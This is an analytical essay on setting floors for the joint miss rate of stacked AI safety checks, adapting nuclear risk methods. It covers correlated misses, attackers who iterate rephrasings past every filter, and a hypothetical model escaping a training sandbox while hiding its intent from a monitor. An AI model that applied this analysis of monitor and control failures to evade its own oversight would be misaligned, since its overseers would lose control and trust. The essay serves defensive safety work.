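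If a filter can only block a request or let it through, two filters that are both wrong about a dangerous request must have given the same answer. Their rate of agreement when both are wrong is therefore always 100%, regardless of how often they miss the same requests. The rate of agreement when at least one is wrong carries over better to such filters. For missed requests, it is the number that both filters let through divided by the number that at least one lets through. For two filters that each miss 1,000 of 10,000 dangerous requests, this rate would be 100/1,900, or about 5%, if their misses were independent, and 500/1,500, or about 33%, if they shared 500 misses.

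Neither measure shows how often dangerous requests get past all the checks. To find out, a developer has to run every check on the same dangerous requests and count those they all miss. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because harmless requests may greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Two filters could agree on 99.9% of all requests and still miss either very different dangerous requests or exactly the same ones.

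Agreement on wrong answers matters more when one model judges another's work. Suppose the judge solves each problem itself and accepts the other model's answer if it matches its own. If the judge makes a different mistake, it rejects the wrong answer anyway. An error gets through only if both models make the same one:

probability of an accepted error = p(the model errs) × p(the judge errs, given that the model did) × p(same wrong answer, given that both err)

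If a model and its judge each err on 10% of four-option questions, and their errors are independent and random, they give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.3% of questions. If the judge errs on 30% of the questions that the model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer in half of those cases, the share is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5%, about five times as much. The paper's main measure corresponds to the last factor, which is how often the two choose the same wrong answer when both err. A developer can use it to detect that a judge is too similar to the model it judges, but needs the other two factors to work out how many errors get through.

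All these probabilities also depend on which inputs the checks receive. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and Eckhardt and Lee average over the inputs a program receives in normal use. People who want a dangerous request to succeed can instead try many versions and keep the ones that get through, which steers them towards requests that are hard for every check. The share of joint misses among the requests a system receives could then be much higher than in a test, even if the checks are the same.

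## How would a floor for stacked checks on learned components be set?

A developer could set a floor by testing all the checks on the same harmful cases, estimating the probability of a failure that defeats every check, or trying a cautious value to see whether it changes a decision. A brief search found no AI standard, risk model or safety case from 2025 or 2026 that sets a minimum joint miss rate, but it could have missed one, for example in the full text of a standard. Using the 1E-5 floor from nuclear power would be a mistake, because people can choose inputs to defeat the checks and one flaw affects every copy of the system.

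### From operator actions to checks

Suppose a company's language model writes replies to the public. Before a reply goes out, a classifier scores it, a second language model reviews it and a human reads it. Any of the three can block the reply, so a harmful reply gets out only if all three miss it. The parts of this system correspond to those of a nuclear risk assessment as follows.

| Reactor | Stack of checks |
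|---|---|
| Upset that requires the operators to act | Harmful output from the learned component |
| Operator action | Check that can block the output |
| Human error probability | Miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that one check lets through |
| Joint human error probability | Joint miss rate, the share that every check lets through |
| Core damage frequency | Harmful outputs released per year |

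The last row is again a product:

harmful outputs released per year = harmful outputs produced per year × joint miss rate

Safety training of the component belongs in the first factor because it reduces the number of harmful outputs the checks have to catch. A developer who measures that number after training and also counts the training as a fourth check takes credit for it twice.

As with operators, each later check needs a conditional probability:

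joint miss rate = p(classifier misses) × p(second model misses, given that the classifier did) × p(human misses, given that both did)

The last term is easy to underestimate. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming their own is no longer an independent check on it. A reviewer who knows that two automated checks have approved a reply may read it less carefully.

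The developer also has to decide what counts as a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a stack that screens AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, using pattern-matching rules and four language models as judges. Both the rules and the judges could refer an action to a human instead of blocking it. A referral is a catch only if someone reads it in time and makes the right decision, and the study had no human reviewer. Counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions.

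### What 3,000 cases can show

Assume that each of the three checks misses 1 harmful reply in 100. If they fail independently, the joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1E-6. The developer then runs 3,000 representative harmful replies through all three checks and finds no joint miss. By the calculation used earlier for simulator trials, the 95% upper bound is

3 / 3,000 = 0.001, or 1E-3

This is a thousand times the product. The developer can claim a lower value only by arguing that the checks are independent, because the test can hardly tell the lower values apart:

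| True joint miss rate | Probability of no joint miss in 3,000 cases | Expected joint misses in ten million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1E-6 | 99.7% | 10 |
| 1E-5 | 97% | 100 |
| 1E-4 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1E-3 | 5% | 10,000 |

The test is still useful because, without it or an argument for independence, the developer could claim only 1E-2, since the joint miss rate cannot be higher than the miss rate of the best check. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1 all fail with a probability of 1E-10 if they are independent, and 0.1 if they always fail together.

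Even a weak correlation has a large effect when the miss rates are low. For two checks with the same miss rate p, and a correlation r between their misses,

joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.01, independence gives 1E-4. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 1.1E-3, and a correlation of 0.43 raises it to 4.4E-3. Yang measured a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of language model judges, counting referrals as misses. Those judges missed far more than 1% of harmful actions, so the figure may not apply to better checks, but it shows that a developer can't treat correlation as a minor correction.

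### A bound from joint testing

The simplest floor is the test's upper bound on the joint miss rate. After 3,000 cases without a joint miss, the developer claims no rate below 1E-3. This floor falls as the evidence grows.

Yang's results show how high such a bound can be. In one set of 129 harmful actions, none got past both the rules and any of the judges, so the upper bound is 2.3%. Of all 560 harmful actions, two got past the rules and all four judges, a joint miss rate of 0.36% with a 95% upper bound of about 1.1%. If five independent checks each missed 10% of cases, their joint miss rate would be only 0.001%.

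A bound of 1E-5 would take about 300,000 cases. No nuclear plant could stage that many accidents, but a developer can run that many harmful replies through automated checks, and the human reviewer needs to see only the ones that both checks miss. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of the 300,000, and the second model misses a third of those. That leaves 1,000 replies for the reviewer, which the developer should mix with harmless ones so that the reviewer does not expect every reply to be harmful. If the reviewer misses 1% of the harmful ones, about 10 replies get past all three checks. The measured joint miss rate is then about 3E-5, which is 30 times the product of the three separate miss rates.

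Finding 300,000 cases that are really different is harder. If they are rewordings of 3,000 original requests, and the checks react the same way to every rewording, the bound is still close to 1E-3. The cases also have to resemble what the component produces. Ghanem proposes comparing a check's miss rate on flaws from the model it supervises with its miss rate on flaws from other sources. If the check misses 5% of the component's own harmful replies but only 1% of those written by human testers, the ratio is 5, and a test that used only the human-written replies would understate the miss rate.

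The bound applies only to the tested versions of the checks, so the developer has to repeat all or a large part of the test after an update, which is the method's main drawback. A supplier may also change a model without making the change obvious. Yang requested one version of a judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had produced the output.

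### An explicit shared-failure event

The alternative is to put an event into the risk model that defeats all the checks at once, like EPRI's event for unanalyzed dependencies. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling high-impact generative AI, does this for a set of detectors. Its upper bound on the joint miss rate has the same form as the earlier formula for a cause that defeats every operator action, with the probability γ in place of q. With γ = 1E-4 and three checks that each miss 1%, the bound is about 1.01E-4. Adding or improving checks cannot bring it down to a target of 1E-5 unless the developer also reduces γ to 1E-5 or less. Eslamimehr's γ is the closest thing to a floor found in the search, but it has no fixed value. Developers would have to estimate it from red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system, and from tests in which the inputs change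 over time.

This estimate faces the same statistical limit as the joint test, since 3,000 cases without a joint miss still allow γ to be as high as 1E-3. But the developer can estimate some causes separately. Suppose that both automated checks and the human's review queue run on the same service, and that replies go out unchecked whenever the service is down. One hour of downtime a year gives

1 / 8,760 = 1.1E-4

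if harmful replies are equally likely at any hour. This one cause is more than a hundred times as likely as the product of the miss rates. The developer can remove it by holding replies until the service is running again, and can use service records to check how often it happens. Blind spots that come from shared training data leave no such record, so their contribution to γ is much harder to estimate.

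*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at a particle accelerator, models the failure of two barriers with the same kind of common-cause term. It suggests making the barriers depend on different physical measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. The fixed payment limit in the earlier invoice example provides similar diversity.

Not every correction for correlation creates a floor. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes layered defenses for government chatbots, combines the independent product with the miss rate of the worst layer:

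corrected rate = (independent product)^(1 − r) × (worst layer's rate)^r

With r = 0.5, three checks that each fail 1% of the time give a joint failure rate of 1E-4. Six such checks give 1E-7, and the rate keeps falling as the developer adds more. A developer who expects some attacks to defeat every layer would therefore need to add a shared-failure term to this formula.

### A judged minimum as a sensitivity test

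A developer with too little data for either method can choose a minimum by judgment and use it only to test whether it would change the decision, as in EPRI's 2016 procedure.

This requires a limit on the acceptable number of harmful outputs and an estimate of how many the checks will face. The critical joint miss rate is

acceptable releases per year / harmful outputs produced per year

If an internal tool produces 1,000 harmful outputs a year and the company could tolerate releasing 5 of them, the critical rate is 5E-3. The bound of 1E-3 from the 3,000-case test is already below that. If a public service produces ten million harmful outputs and could tolerate releasing 100, the critical rate is 1E-5. The product of 1E-6, which assumes the checks are independent, would meet that rate, but a minimum of 1E-3 would not, so the decision depends on whether the checks are independent.

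For the three checks in the example, 1E-3 would be a reasonable first choice for the minimum. It matches the bound from the test and is a tenth of each check's miss rate. NRC's floor is also a tenth of its lowest typical value for one action, though only judgment supports that ratio. The minimum may need to be much higher, since the British regulator's limit for a group of low-integrity computer systems is about 0.1.

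### Why 1E-5 does not carry over

The accidents that reactor operators face mostly don't depend on what would confuse them. A pump does not fail in a particular way because an earlier crew handled that failure badly. But people who want a harmful reply from a language model can keep changing their request until one version works. Even if only 1 in 100,000 random variations gets past all the checks, someone who uses a program to try 100,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

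Yang warns that results obtained without such an attacker should not be taken as evidence of protection against one. Changing the subject matter alone can weaken a check. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in one collection and 53% in another that covered areas such as cloud services, although nobody had adapted the actions in either one to defeat the rules.

Operators also receive new information as an accident develops. If the crew misjudges the state of the plant, the falling water level gives them another chance to notice the mistake. The three checks in the example all read the same finished reply, so a later check gets no new evidence that an earlier one has failed.

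After a developer updates a model, evidence about the old version may no longer apply. Plants can retrain their operators, but an update can be closer to replacing the whole crew overnight, which plants do not do.

The number of attempts makes an even larger difference. With a joint miss rate of 1E-5 and ten million harmful attempts, the expected number of joint misses is

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100

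*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the probability of at least one success in N independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the joint miss rate. Here that probability is practically 100%, and keeping it below 5% would require a joint miss rate of about 5E-9. By contrast, if a hundred reactors each had one upset every ten years that depended entirely on a series of operator actions, a joint error probability of 1E-5 would mean one failure across the fleet every 10,000 years.

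The attempts are not independent either, because every copy of the system has the same flaws. If someone publishes a wording that gets past all three checks, and 1% of the ten million attempts use it, 100,000 harmful replies get out instead of 100. A mistaken belief in one control room does not spread to other plants like this. However, a developer can correct the flaw in every copy at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a commitment by the developer to bring the risk back below a threshold within about a month of identifying that the risk is rising towards that threshold. If the 100,000 harmful replies were spread evenly over a year, about 8,000 would get out each month, so an average joint miss rate is incomplete without an estimate of how quickly the developer would find and fix a flaw.

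### Does a floor hide improvement or suggest false precision?

As with operators, a fixed floor can hide improvements. If the developer halves the miss rate of each check to 0.5%, the independent product falls from 1E-6 to 1.25E-7, but with a floor of 1E-3 the claimed joint miss rate stays at 1E-3, so the developer has less reason to improve the checks.

But improving one check does not always improve the stack. In Yang's study, additional rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, yet they caught no harmful action that any group of three judges had let through. A blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught a few that had got past three judges. A floor based on joint testing would rightly stay the same after the cloud rules were added, and it could fall after an addition like the blocklist if the developer tested enough cases.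 The objection is strong against a permanent minimum set by judgment, so such a minimum should be used only as a sensitivity test. The developer should also report the number of joint misses and the size of the test, so that readers can see progress the floor hides.

A floor also makes an uncertain judgment look like a measurement. The usual reply is that a product of 1E-6, obtained by multiplying the checks' miss rates, looks even more precise and has less support. That reply is fair when the inputs resemble the test cases. It is weaker when attackers adapt, because no single number can describe the stack when the joint miss rate depends on who is attacking, how much time they have and what they already know.

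For adaptive attackers, a developer can measure how much effort a successful attack takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* relies on a red team whose members are, on average, more competent than individual novice misusers, have competitive resources and are well motivated. If such a team needs weeks to get past the checks, the developer has useful evidence even without a joint miss rate. A floor can still cover accidental harmful outputs, as long as the developer does not apply it to deliberate attacks.

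### What AI safety cases and standards do so far

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear power and other industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about them for the most capable AI systems as "nascent". Layered protection is common advice, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "nobody says what a layer is worth".

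The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring estimates of the remaining risk that consider how well controls work in combination. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls for quantified targets for reducing risk, and for evidence that the risk left after safeguards is below the target for each hazard. A developer who multiplied miss rates to provide that evidence would need a floor, or some other limit on the credit for independence between checks.

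Work on functional safety, which concerns equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, has concentrated on making redundant parts differ from one another. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) presents the approach of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI. Redundant AI components can come from different teams, use different training data and labeling rules, or run on different hardware. These measures could justify a lower γ, but someone still has to measure how much lower. The search found no international standard that assigns a number to a particular kind of diversity.

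### Where a floor would enter OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company states that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training run of a frontier model continues. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

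According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines combine several protections, including training that discourages harmful behavior, isolated computing environments called sandboxes, and live monitoring. An alert would notify a person on call and automatically pause the training run. The article gives no probability that these protections would all fail together.

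In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described four layers of protection and a review at each stage of whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. A floor would apply in these reviews if the reviewers combined the failure probabilities of the separate layers.

As an illustration, suppose a model in training tries to reach the internet. Assume that the sandbox, the monitor, the automatic pause and the person on call each fail once in a hundred attempts. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1E-8. But if the pause and the person both depend on an alert from the monitor, neither can help when the monitor misses the attempt. The attempt then succeeds if the sandbox fails and either the monitor misses it or both responses to the alert fail:

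0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1E-4

The correct result is 10,000 times the simple product, even though it includes only one link so far, the shared alert. A floor of 1E-5 would still be only a tenth of the correct result, so the reviewers, like nuclear analysts, have to account for the known links before applying a floor.

The floor would then cover links between the checks that the calculation leaves out. A model capable enough to find a gap in the sandbox might also be better at hiding its actions from the monitor. OpenAI notes that a model is harder to monitor if it does not state its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. OpenAI has its strongest models continuously try to break out of the research environment. If these exercises ran with the monitor on, OpenAI could count the attempts that both escaped the sandbox and raised no alert. After 3,000 sufficiently different attempts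 with no such case, it could support a joint failure rate of about 1E-3 per attempt. That rate would apply only to the models and safeguards tested, so a more capable model would need a new test.
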